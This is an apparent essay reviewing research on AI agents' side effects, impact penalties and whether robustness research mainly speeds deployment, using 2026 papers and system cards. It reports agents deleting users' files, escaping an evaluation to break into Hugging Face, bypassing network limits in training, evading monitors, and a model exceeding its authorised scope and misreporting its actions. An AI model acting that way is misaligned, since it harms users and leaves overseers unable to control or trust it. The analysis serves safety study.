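OpenAI said the files were lost because the model tried to redirect $HOME, the setting that holds the location of a user's personal folder, to a temporary folder and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. An impact penalty based on the agent's own predictions would probably not have prevented this, since the agent expected to delete only temporary files. A sandbox limits the damage whether or not the agent foresees it. The lost database is a better case for a penalty, because running destructive tests was part of the agent's plan.

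OpenAI had some warning of the file deletions. Its June 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report published with the model, put unauthorised destructive actions at severity level 3, which covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's simulations suggested that Sol took level 3 actions more often than the earlier GPT-5.5. According to 0dev's *OpenAI mitigates Codex file deletion issue caused by GPT-5.6 models*, a news summary, OpenAI responded to the deletions by instructing Codex, its coding agent, not to reuse system settings such as $HOME, strengthening automatic checks on risky delete commands, and adding safety training.

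### How OpenAI scores destructive actions

In 2025, OpenAI treated data loss as a distinct risk, giving it a section in the system cards for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and GPT-5.2-Codex in December (OpenAI, 2025).

According to the GPT-5.3-Codex card of February 2026, OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. It therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. It also built an evaluation that measures whether the model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The problem resembles the sushi gridworld, where the agent should not interfere with changes that other people cause.

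OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and counted how often an action was flagged as seriously misaligned. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports about half as many flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions or deleting data, in realistic browsing and office settings. However, the flag count includes only what the monitoring detects, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to.

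Another test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds its scope by going beyond the target the user has authorised. OpenAI built the test after its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform used by AI developers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two models in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, AISI counted how often a model completed an unauthorized attack on the software supply chain, for example by inserting malicious code into open-source software.

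| Model | OpenAI's test: went beyond the authorised target | AISI's test: completed an unsanctioned attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The two tests rank Sol and Astra in opposite orders. AISI ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the models may have suspected they were in a simulation. OpenAI's figure for Sol also excludes production safeguards. But AISI found that Astra sometimes continued after being told that anything unlisted was out of scope, and sometimes took an action after reasoning that it was out of scope. A score of 0% on one test is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will behave elsewhere. OpenAI similarly cautions in the Astra card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

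Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model carried on without asking the user for permission. It also did not always report accurately what it had done, and users cannot repair a side effect they don't know about.

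Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its scope and still let it push through obstacles. Designers face much the same problem when setting the penalty weight λ, but they can adjust that single number, whereas an agent's persistence comes from its training as a whole.

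### A penalty for harming absent teams

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested an explicit side-effect penalty on language-model agents. Two agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks in the same code repository and earn separate points. Each can edit only its own files and must ask a reviewer for any other change. Alice's task requires a change to one of Bob's files. When the reviewer becomes unavailable, Bob can still make the change for her, which the researchers call a favour, although nobody has told him to help and he earns no points for it.

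Other teams' services use some of the same files, but these teams have no agent present to object. In a "trap" task, the obvious change breaks one of their services, while a more careful change would help Alice without harming anyone. For example, Alice may need to process 1,000 items per page when the shared limit is 100. Bob could raise the limit for every service or add a separate setting for hers.

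Across four models, 58.8% of runs included at least one favour, and 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks did harm. The share of harmful favours was between 25% and 75.2% for three of the models, but at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which usually found the careful change without any penalty.

The researchers then tested ways to reduce the harm, using GPT-6 Luna in 20 runs of ten trap tasks each. The agents normally earned 10 points for every test their work passed. Under the penalty, every agent also lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed. They stated this rule in the prompt and showed the agents a running record of their penalties, without retraining the model.

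They compared the penalty with two kinds of automatic error report, which had no effect on the score. The basic report listed the failed tests and the files responsible. The detailed report also identified the exact change that caused each failure. The last two columns below convert the percentages into numbers of favours.

| Condition | Tasks with a completed favour | Favours that did harm | Harmful favours in 200 tasks | Harmless favours in 200 tasks |
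|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 |
| Basic error report | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 |
| Detailed error report | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 |

With the penalty, the agents completed 14 fewer favours, and Alice's success rate fell by the same 7 percentage points. But they did half as many harmful favours and 20 more harmless ones, so most of the benefit came from choosing safer changes, not from refusing to help. In one of the exceptions, Bob made a harmless change without the penalty, but with it he only endorsed the proposal and left the file alone.

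The results come from one model and a small number of runs. The fall in favours could plausibly be due to chance, but the fall in harm is much harder to attribute to chance. The detailed report prevented almost as many harmful favours as the penalty did and allowed 33 more favours overall, so deducting points may matter less than showing the agent what it broke.

This penalty is also easier to get right than a general impact penalty, because the absent teams' tests already define what counts as harm and the researchers didn't need to measure change in general. A penalty on every edit to a shared file would not have distinguished between the two ways of helping Alice, raising the common limit and adding a new setting, because both change one file. The experiment shows that an agent can respond sensibly to an accurate measure of side effects, but it doesn't show how to get one when nobody has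 written the tests.

Choudhury and colleagues also tried changing the rules. In a separate set of runs that mixed trap tasks with harmless ones, telling agents to ask only the reviewer for changes reduced the share of tasks with a favour from 86% to 61%. The share of trap favours that did harm stayed at about 44%, because Bob could still see Alice's requests in the shared channel and act on them. Telling agents to make only the changes their own task needed eliminated favours, but Alice could not finish any of her tasks.

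Keeping the reviewer available worked best. In a smaller test of 100 tasks, favours disappeared and Alice's success rate rose from 54% to 93%. But the reviewer was a script that approved only harmless changes. A human reviewer would be slower and make mistakes.

### Teaching agents what their tools do

An agent may cause less damage if it can tell which of its actions are irreversible. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which every tool has one of four labels.

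- A pure tool only calculates something, such as the date of next Friday.
- A read tool looks at stored information without changing it.
- A write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, such as moving a meeting.
- A destructive tool makes a change that nobody can take back, such as deleting an event or sending an email.

Each tool also has a list of what it reads and changes. A program replays the agent's actions and checks them against these lists. The agent fails a task if it changes anything outside the goal, takes a destructive action without the user's confirmation, repeats an action such as sending an email, or changes something without reading its current state.

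The declarations supply much of what the formal measures lack on a real computer, including a list of things that can change and a rule for deciding which changes matter. They also contain human judgement. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but Kovalenko and Redchych call it destructive because the recipient will have read it.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on examples of correct behaviour. Before training, it took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After a first round, it took none. They then tested versions of the model in an online shop, where destructive actions include paying for or cancelling an order. The shop's tools had not appeared in training.

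| Version of the model | Success on office tasks | Success on shop tasks | Unconfirmed destructive actions in 547 shop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on correct examples | 99.2% | 82.6% | 24 |
| Same, with effect labels shown to the model and some tools renamed | 99.2% | 83.9% | 19 |
| Same as the second row, with examples of declining when no tool fits | 99.0% | 73.9% | 64 |
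| Second row, then trained to prefer correct actions to mistakes | 99.4% | 67.1% | 5 |

Training made the model more successful in the shop but less careful. It had learned to ask before using particular office tools, and this habit only partly carried over to unfamiliar tools. Showing the model the labels helped a little. Training on pairs of correct and mistaken actions made it more cautious, but it then succeeded less often than the original model, which had been almost as careful.

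Larger models may generalise better, so these numbers are weak evidence about frontier systems. But they do show that a safeguard against side effects can fail for lack of out-of-distribution robustness, as when an agent learns to ask for confirmation in the office but does not ask in the shop.

### Repairing damage afterwards

When prevention fails, an agent may still be able to limit the harm. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what people want an agent to do in that situation. In one scenario, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel instead of a private one. It then deletes the message, checks who still has access, shares the file in the correct channel and tells the people concerned what happened.

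The researchers used a language model to write 775 scenarios of this kind, along with possible recovery plans. They asked 20 people with programming skills to compare plans and explain their choices. From the answers they derived eight qualities, including speed, thoroughness, avoidance of new harm and respect for the user's choices. They then collected 1,130 comparisons in which people rated two plans on these qualities and chose the better one. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when these were less thorough or did less to prevent the problem from recurring.

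For 130 pairs of plans, two people chose independently between the plans, and their agreement was low, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues interpret this as real disagreement about what a good recovery is. If they are right, a system trained on the combined judgements may choose a plan that many users would not want.

BackBench tests recovery with 50 tasks on a virtual Linux computer where something has already gone wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed ten plans for each task, and a second model chose one for Claude to carry out. The second model was either a small model trained on the human comparisons or GPT-4.1 following a written list of the eight qualities. Human judges then compared these attempts with those of Claude working alone.

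The version with the trained model scored 120 points higher than Claude alone on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, so judges would prefer its attempt about 67% of the time. The version with the written list scored 75 points higher than Claude alone, so judges would prefer its attempt about 61% of the time. The advantage was greatest when the agent had 15 steps instead of 50.

These scores measure which attempt people preferred, not how often the agent repaired the damage. The method also starts after the harm has been detected, and Li and colleagues assume that detection is reliable. An agent that misreports its actions, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did, would make detection harder. Some damage also can't be repaired. The agent can delete the spreadsheet from the channel, but colleagues who have read it will still know what it contained.

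Recovery, such as restoring a deleted file, is a desirable form of offsetting, like closing the front door after opening it to go to the shop. An impact penalty with a stepwise inaction baseline could discourage both, because it would count undoing the first change as a second change.

### What developers rely on

OpenAI's main safeguards limit what the agent can reach. By default, Codex runs in a sandbox with no network access and can edit files only in the current project. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the user can approve running it with full access. OpenAI also instructs the agent to ask the user about conflicting edits before it continues. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began monitoring all external use of the model that involves tools.

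A sandbox works like a whitelist, and it doesn't require the agent to predict its effects or care about them. However, users can switch it off, as the three developers who complained about Sol had done. It can also have gaps. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a supposedly offline training run got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

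The reward for leaving a user's edits alone comes closest to an impact penalty. It fits the general formula if the baseline is the user's version of the files and the deviation measure records only whether the agent has reverted their edits. But it covers only one kind of damage, which OpenAI had already seen. The GPT-5.3-Codex card's section on destructive actions describes no general penalty on change.

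OpenAI's published safeguards against destructive actions therefore consist of permissions, confirmations, instructions, monitoring and training on specific failures. This evidence does not cover Anthropic or Google, and a developer could use an impact penalty in training without mentioning it in a system card.

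## The argument that robustness work mainly speeds up deployment

Robustness research tries to prevent failures caused by a change in an AI system's surroundings, such as when an agent that learned to ask for confirmation in a simulated office does not ask in an online shop. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) rates this research well below work on side effects. His main reason is that companies will use robustness research to release AI systems sooner, and the systems will be no more reliable at release.

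### Robustness and side effects

Out-of-distribution robustness is reliability under conditions that differ from those in training, such as a new office or a redesigned web page. Adversarial robustness is reliability when an attacker looks for a system's weaknesses and chooses inputs to make it fail, for example by planting instructions in a document that an agent will read.

A robot can break a vase through poor robustness or as a side effect. Suppose the designer subtracts 10 points for every broken vase and trains the robot in daylight, where it learns to avoid vases. Later, under dim yellow lamps, it mistakes a vase for a shadow and drives through it. The reward was right, but the robot's vision failed in unfamiliar light, so this is a failure of out-of-distribution robustness. If a prankster had covered the vase with a pattern that confuses the camera, it would be a failure of adversarial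 robustness.

If the reward didn't include vases, as in the original example, the broken vase is a side effect. Turning on the lights would have helped the robot that had learned to avoid vases, but it makes no difference to one whose reward omits them.

### Critch's scores

Critch scored ten research areas out of 10 for helpfulness, educational value and neglect. Helpfulness is how much contributions to an area are likely to help existential safety, which he defines as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. In this score, he accounted for the fact that companies with no interest in safety may also use the results. Educational value is how much a researcher worried about such risks would learn from the area, and neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks is needed.

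| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 8 |
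| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Critch's scores support ranking side-effect minimization above robustness, but it comes sixth for helpfulness, so they don't support treating it as a top priority. He scores the two areas equally for educational value and gives no separate score for adversarial robustness. He also distinguishes existential safety from safety in general, which includes the safety of driverless cars, so a low score doesn't mean that robustness is unimportant for a car or a hospital.

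He calls the scores "entirely subjective" and says he made them with almost no deference to other researchers. They came from two years of writing and thinking about the subject, but he doesn't derive them from a formula, so scores of 4 and 1 don't mean that side-effect work is four times as valuable.

There is clear evidence that Critch holds this ranking, but not that any other researcher does. He wrote that others might share his views but named nobody. Ben Pace commented that he was glad to have read the post but did not really share its perspective. Another commenter, Raemon, voted highly for it but was unsure whether to agree. Koen Holtman liked Critch's method of choosing topics but reached quite different conclusions with it. He would lower the scores for interpretability, fairness and accountability, because governments could already hold AI companies to the record-keeping and audit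 requirements they set for medical equipment makers. Other researchers may still agree with Critch about robustness and side effects.

### From better robustness to an earlier release

Critch's first argument against robustness research has four premises.

1. A developer releases a system once its reliability reaches some level, X.
2. Robustness research helps systems reach X sooner.
3. The developer releases the system when it reaches X and doesn't wait for further improvement.
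4. Releasing an equally reliable system sooner does not make humanity safer.

If all four are true, robustness research does little for existential safety. Suppose a company will release a delivery robot when its reliability reaches 50 on some scale. Reliability is now 40 and rises by 5 points a quarter, so the company releases the robot after six months. If robustness research triples the rate to 15 points a quarter, reliability reaches 50 after two months. Customers get an equally reliable robot four months earlier.

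Critch says that robustness research has little direct value for humanity's long-term fate, but he does not conclude that people should fear it for bringing powerful systems closer. He is harsher about AI alignment research, which tries to make a system do what its user wants. He thinks it also speeds up deployment, which leaves society less time to agree on treaties about AI. If that lost time counts against alignment research, it should count against robustness research too, so the fourth premise may understate his case.

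Critch's second argument is that people in this field rarely reflect on the structure of society, and so are collectively blind to the consequences of the technologies they help to build. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to the post, found this plausible but did not know which bad consequences Critch had in mind. He also thought this blindness might affect what a newcomer learns from colleagues more than it affects the value of the field's progress.

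### Christiano's objection and Critch's reply

Christiano mainly objected to the first premise. He thought it more plausible that developers weigh several qualities together, and he suggested a rule under which they release a system once its reliability and speed add up to some total.

Suppose the total is 100, and reliability and speed both start at 40. If each gains 5 points a quarter, the company releases the system after two quarters, with both at 50. If robustness research raises the gain in reliability to 15 points a quarter, the company releases it after one quarter, with reliability at 55 and speed at 45. The release comes sooner, but the system is more reliable.

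Critch replied that reliability dominates decisions about real technology so much that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. The disagreement is therefore about how much weight developers give to reliability. The table applies the same starting points and rates to a company that waits until a weighted average of reliability and speed reaches 50, a rule that matches Christiano's when the weights are equal.

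| Weight on reliability | Release without extra research | Release with extra research | Reliability at release without it | Reliability at release with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 quarters | 1.33 quarters | 50 | 60 |
| 50% | 2 quarters | 1 quarter | 50 | 55 |
| 90% | 2 quarters | 0.71 quarters | 50 | 50.7 |
| 100% | 2 quarters | 0.67 quarters | 50 | 50 |

Critch's conclusion can hold even if reliability is not the only factor. If reliability has a weight of 90%, the research brings the release forward by almost four months and adds less than 1 point of reliability. If the weight is 50%, it adds 5 points. Neither Critch nor Christiano cited data on past releases, so it is unclear from their exchange which weight is realistic.

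Both rules also keep the company's standard fixed, which is hard to reconcile with another part of Critch's post. He argues that technical research helps existential safety mainly by showing that something is feasible, so that governments can demand it without companies objecting that it is impossible. Robustness research could have the same effect. If a regulator saw that 55 was achievable and raised the required level from 50 to 55, the company with the faster research would release its robot after one quarter, and the robot would be both earlier and more reliable than before. Critch would need a reason to think that governments will respond to progress in interpretability or fairness but not to progress in robustness.

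### Reliability that the developer cannot measure

Christiano thought Critch had said little about a more basic disagreement. He described robustness research as trying to find out whether a system will consistently have some property when people can test for it only during training. He wrote that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as a problem if they had seen it in training. For them, making good behaviour carry over to new conditions is a large part of the problem.

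Critch raises a similar question himself. He imagines society repeating an operation, such as handing a task to an AI system, a million times. To be just 55% sure that none of the million leads to disaster, people would have to be about 99.99994% sure of each one. He asks how anyone could know that an operation will be safe a million times in a changing setting if it was safe the first 1,000 times in a controlled one. He calls this a robustness question and treats it as a reason to study the field, but not as a reason to expect its results to help.

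The argument about release dates has a weakness, because a company can apply its release standard only to the reliability it measures. Suppose two delivery robots both score 50 in the company's tests, but in customers' homes one falls to 30 and the other only to 45. The company would release either robot on the same day. Research that produced the second robot would make the released product more reliable without changing the release date.

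This requires the company's tests to miss the difference, which seems likely with common methods. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that benchmarks for AI agents usually report one accuracy figure from a single run in a fixed environment. That figure doesn't measure how the agent would handle a rephrased instruction or a new data format. If the company instead ran long trials in many homes, it would notice the difference, and Critch's argument would apply again.

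### Whether robustness comes with general capability

If robustness improves whenever models become more capable, companies will get much of it without dedicated research, and such research would matter less for both safety and release dates. Under Critch's rule, research that raises progress from 5 to 6 points a quarter brings the delivery robot's release forward by a month. If general progress already supplies 15 points a quarter, the same research brings it forward by about four days.

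In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. For 26 chat models, they combined the results of twelve capability tests into a single score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For image models, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

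| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| Language questions selected because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| Language questions altered with typos, paraphrases and similar changes | 65.5% |
| Language questions with stronger alterations | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals) written by people | −31.4% |
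| Jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |
| Jailbreaks computed from a model's internal gradients | −28.4% |
| Images with small changes computed to mislead the model | −41.8% |

Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. The photographs come closest to testing out-of-distribution robustness, since nobody altered them to deceive a model, and the correlation there is nearly perfect. The altered language questions are less informative because the ordinary versions already had a correlation of 61.7%, so a capable model may score well on the altered ones just because it is good at the task.

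Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will persist as models grow. This advice would justify a low score for out-of-distribution robustness, but for a different reason from Critch's. Critch expects the research to bring releases forward, whereas their results suggest that much of the improvement in robustness would happen without it. Their advice would not lower the priority of defences against jailbreaks.

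Rabanser and colleagues avoid the problem with the altered questions by measuring how much of its original accuracy an agent keeps after a change. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that falls from 50% to 45%. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer-service and general-assistant tasks. Most models scored near the maximum when tools returned errors or data arrived in a different format, but scores varied much more when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Larger models were generally more robust, though the tests covered only some of the changes an agent would meet in practice.

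Smaller studies of language models give mixed results. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested them on text split into unusual chunks. On a multilingual question-answering test, a model with 4 billion parameters lost 14.65% of its score and one with 14 billion lost 10.84%. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gave 21 models of up to 7 billion parameters a task with examples, some of which were wrongly labeled. Among the models that could do the task, those with more capacity tolerated more wrong labels.

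The pattern does not hold in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which compares reward models, which score answers, at three sizes. The middle size generally resisted attacks best, and one attack succeeded more often as model size increased. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports a public competition to attack 22 AI agents, also found only a limited correlation between an agent's robustness and its capability.

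*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports how 18 models did on a test of prompt injection, in which an agent has to ignore instructions planted in the data it reads. It also lists their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4.1-nano and Llama-3.3-70B both scored about 50% on the science questions, but GPT-4.1-nano resisted 94% of the attacks and Llama-3.3-70B only 31%. These percentages leave out invalid responses, which were more than half of the total for some models, so the prompt injection ranking is uncertain.

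Correlations from so few models can mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two other safety tests across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. Correlations also depend on how a test is scored. One test measured how well models recognised unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. Its scores correlated strongly with general knowledge (0.71) when they counted both safe and unsafe records, but weakly (0.16) when they counted only the safe ones.

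Two tests with the same label may also measure different things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Anyone claiming that "robustness" rises with capability therefore needs to specify the test.

The studies suggest that larger and more capable models handle many ordinary changes in their inputs better, but that size and capability don't reliably protect them against deliberate attacks. This weakens the case for general research on out-of-distribution robustness more than the case for research on attacks. The studies do not show whether reliability determines when companies release their systems.

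### What decides a release

There is less evidence on that question. Rabanser and colleagues measured overall reliability by combining robustness with how consistently an agent behaves when it repeats a task and how well it predicts its own failures. They found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more.

Critch's argument predicts a nearly constant level of reliability, because every developer would release at about X. But if the models of early 2024 had already reached X, the developers of later models did not have to wait for reliability. Something else, such as accuracy on difficult tasks, must have determined when those models were ready. We would also expect these figures if companies paid little attention to reliability. The figures cover only released models, so they cannot show how many others a reliability standard held back.

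The required level of reliability also depends on the use. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a programmer checks their work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable where nobody checks the result. Even rare failures, such as exposing private data, can prevent its use where the stakes are high. So Critch's first premise is more plausible for systems that act alone. Those are probably the systems that matter most for existential safety, so the popularity of coding assistants is only a limited objection to his argument.

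Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into regular use, much as regulators certify aircraft. If companies followed this advice, their decisions would fit Critch's first premise more closely. The third premise might still fail, because an authority that sets a minimum can raise it.

The clearest recent case is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become better at finishing tasks, but OpenAI gave more weight to its failure to stay within scope. This supports the first premise, though it is only one case and the explanation comes from OpenAI. It does not show that OpenAI would release the model as soon as it met its predecessors' standard.

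### Whether side-effect work would speed up deployment too

GPT-6.1 Astra's failing was closer to a side effect than to a lack of robustness, because users could object to what the model did beyond its task even under familiar conditions. Research that kept the model to its task would therefore have helped OpenAI release it on time. By Critch's reasoning, that research would deserve the same low score as robustness work.

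Research speeds deployment when it addresses the problem holding up release. Suppose the company will not release the delivery robot until it is reliable enough and has stopped damaging customers' homes. At the present pace, the robot will meet the reliability standard after one quarter and the damage standard after three. Faster robustness research would not change the release date, but faster work on side effects could bring it forward by up to two quarters.

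Critch partly accepts this. He expects that once developers have dealt well enough with the harm a single system causes to outsiders, they will be able to "roll out legally admissible products". He expects harm from interactions between systems to quickly become a problem after that. He also uses the argument about speed against preference learning, which he scores at 1, and against alignment research in general, but not against side-effect work.

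One possible reason to treat the two areas differently is that harmful tendencies may not fade as models improve. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general capability and its safety, measured as a lower inclination towards dangerous behaviour. The correlation for difficult photographs is nearly perfect. However, the benchmark covers dangers such as cyberattacks and does not directly measure ordinary side effects like deleted files. The comparison also concerns how much dedicated research adds, not when companies release their products.

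Christiano's rule does not favour side-effect work either. If developers weigh several qualities together, reducing side effects makes the released system safer, but so does improving robustness. The argument about release dates can favour side-effect work only where a company would release a system despite its side effects, for instance because other people bear the harm. Research on those side effects would not bring the release forward, but the company would need some other reason to use the research.

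## Neglect, harm to third parties and catastrophe: the other grounds for the ranking

Three other arguments for ranking side-effect work above robustness do not depend on when companies release their systems. One is that companies will pay for robustness anyway. The others are that side-effect research could protect people who never agreed to a system's use, and that it might prevent a catastrophe.

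### What companies will pay for

A company can't sell an agent that stops working whenever a web page changes, so it has a commercial reason to fund robustness research. Critch argues that robustness has therefore never been especially neglected and is unlikely to be in the future, though he thought it had received too little attention within reinforcement learning.

Harm to outsiders gives a company less reason to act. For example, a delivery robot might save its owner ten minutes by blocking a wheelchair ramp that someone else needs. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, quote Matheny's similar argument that the risk of human extinction is a market failure, because a person who pays to reduce it gets no noticeable benefit in return. Critch and Krueger do not rank the 29 research directions they discuss, but Critch published his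 scores later that year.

Because his scores for neglect measure missing technical progress, an area can attract many researchers and still be neglected.

| Research area | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Side-effect minimization | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Critch does not combine these neglect scores with his scores for helpfulness, but multiplying the two gives a rough idea of how much the forecast matters. In 2020, side-effect work gets 4 × 5 = 20, and robustness would need a helpfulness of about 6.7 to match it. With the 2030 forecast, side-effect work gets 4 × 4 = 16, and robustness would need a helpfulness of 16, which is above the scale's maximum of 10. Someone who accepts the forecast could therefore consider robustness extremely helpful and still prefer side-effect work. If the neglect score for robustness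 stayed at 3, a helpfulness of 5.3 would be enough to match side-effect work in 2030.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2030 yet, but robustness was far from solved in 2026. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested language-model agents that received advice from a malicious adviser. Claude Opus 4.8's performance fell by 10% when merging code and by 75% when navigating websites. This tests adversarial robustness, which Critch did not score. However, Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents coped poorly with rephrased instructions, which can occur without an attacker. Commercial demand has led to a lot of research, but agents are not yet reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

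Side-effect research has also grown. Kovalenko and Redchych list several projects on language-model agents. ToolEmu (2024) replaces an agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that researchers can test the agent without causing real damage. Progent (2025) gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR (2026) blocks calls that are hard to reverse. Most of this work tests agents or restrains them from outside, and much less of it trains them to avoid side effects.

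Companies also have a reason to prevent side effects that annoy their customers, as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. They may act on harm to outsiders too when it is clear who is responsible, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The neglect argument is therefore weak for side effects in general, but much stronger for harm to outsiders that nobody can trace to one company.

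### Accidents and externalities

Critch divides side effects in roughly this way. Suppose that a farmer uses an AI agent to control irrigation.

- An accident harms the people the system works for. The agent floods the farmer's own seedlings.
- A unilateral externality harms other people through the system's own actions. The agent pumps so much groundwater that a neighbour's well runs dry.
- A multilateral externality comes from the interaction of a system with other systems or people. Ten farms have irrigation agents, each of which pumps an amount that would be harmless on its own, and together they dry up the well.

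Critch thinks externalities are harder to detect and avoid than accidents, and that multilateral ones are the hardest. Harm is easier to define and punish in law when one party is responsible. He also argues that agents complicate each other's surroundings, so an agent dealing with others has less capacity to consider outsiders. He expects side-effect research to remain neglected because multilateral externalities get too little legal attention.

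He gave side-effect work only a moderate score for helpfulness because most of it concerned accidents. The score therefore reflects the field as it was in 2020, and he would presumably score research on externalities higher. But that makes his ranking a weak argument for the existing impact penalties, most of which were designed for a single agent.

The ten farms show why such a penalty can fail. Suppose the well runs dry if the farms pump more than 100 units a day, and each of the ten agents pumps 12, for a total of 120. An agent is penalized 50 points if the well runs dry but would not have done so had that agent done nothing. Without any one agent, the other nine would still have pumped 108 units and dried up the well, so all ten agents have a penalty of zero. The same flaw appears when two agents could each complete a task alone.

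The designers could instead compare the result with a world in which none of the agents pumps, and subtract 50 points from every agent if the well runs dry. This would correct the baseline, but no agent could save the well by itself. An agent that stopped pumping would lose its harvest and still lose the 50 points. Two agents would have to stop, or all ten would have to cut back to 10 units, so they need a way to agree on a limit and to know that the others will keep to it. Critch similarly places particular value on work that helps AI systems and their designers achieve common knowledge of how to avoid externalities, meaning that everyone knows the rules and knows that everyone else knows them.

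The shared penalty that Choudhury and colleagues tested reduced harm to absent teams, but in their experiment one agent could prevent the harm by choosing a more careful change. The farms' problem is harder because no agent can prevent the harm alone.

In his replies to Critch's post, Christiano doubted that problems between many systems call for this kind of technical research. He argued that if AI systems reliably serve their users, firms and governments can use them too, and existing institutions such as markets and democracies can handle many of the conflicts. He considered improving those institutions one of the most important things to do, but did not think computer scientists were the best people for the job. The farmers, for example, could set up a water authority with meters and quotas.

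Critch replied that making everyone's agents more effective does not automatically make society healthier, and might speed up a destructive outcome. He wants developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, which includes being transparent and visibly fair. He also attributed the largest share of his estimated risk of existential failure to problems other than individual systems having the wrong objectives.

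In the case of the well, Christiano's answer seems better because a quota, unlike a penalty on each agent, addresses the problem directly. But a quota works only if the agents obey it and someone can check what they are doing, and technical research could help with both. The argument from externalities therefore supports work on monitoring and cooperation between agents more than work on better measures of one agent's impact.

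### A million small risks

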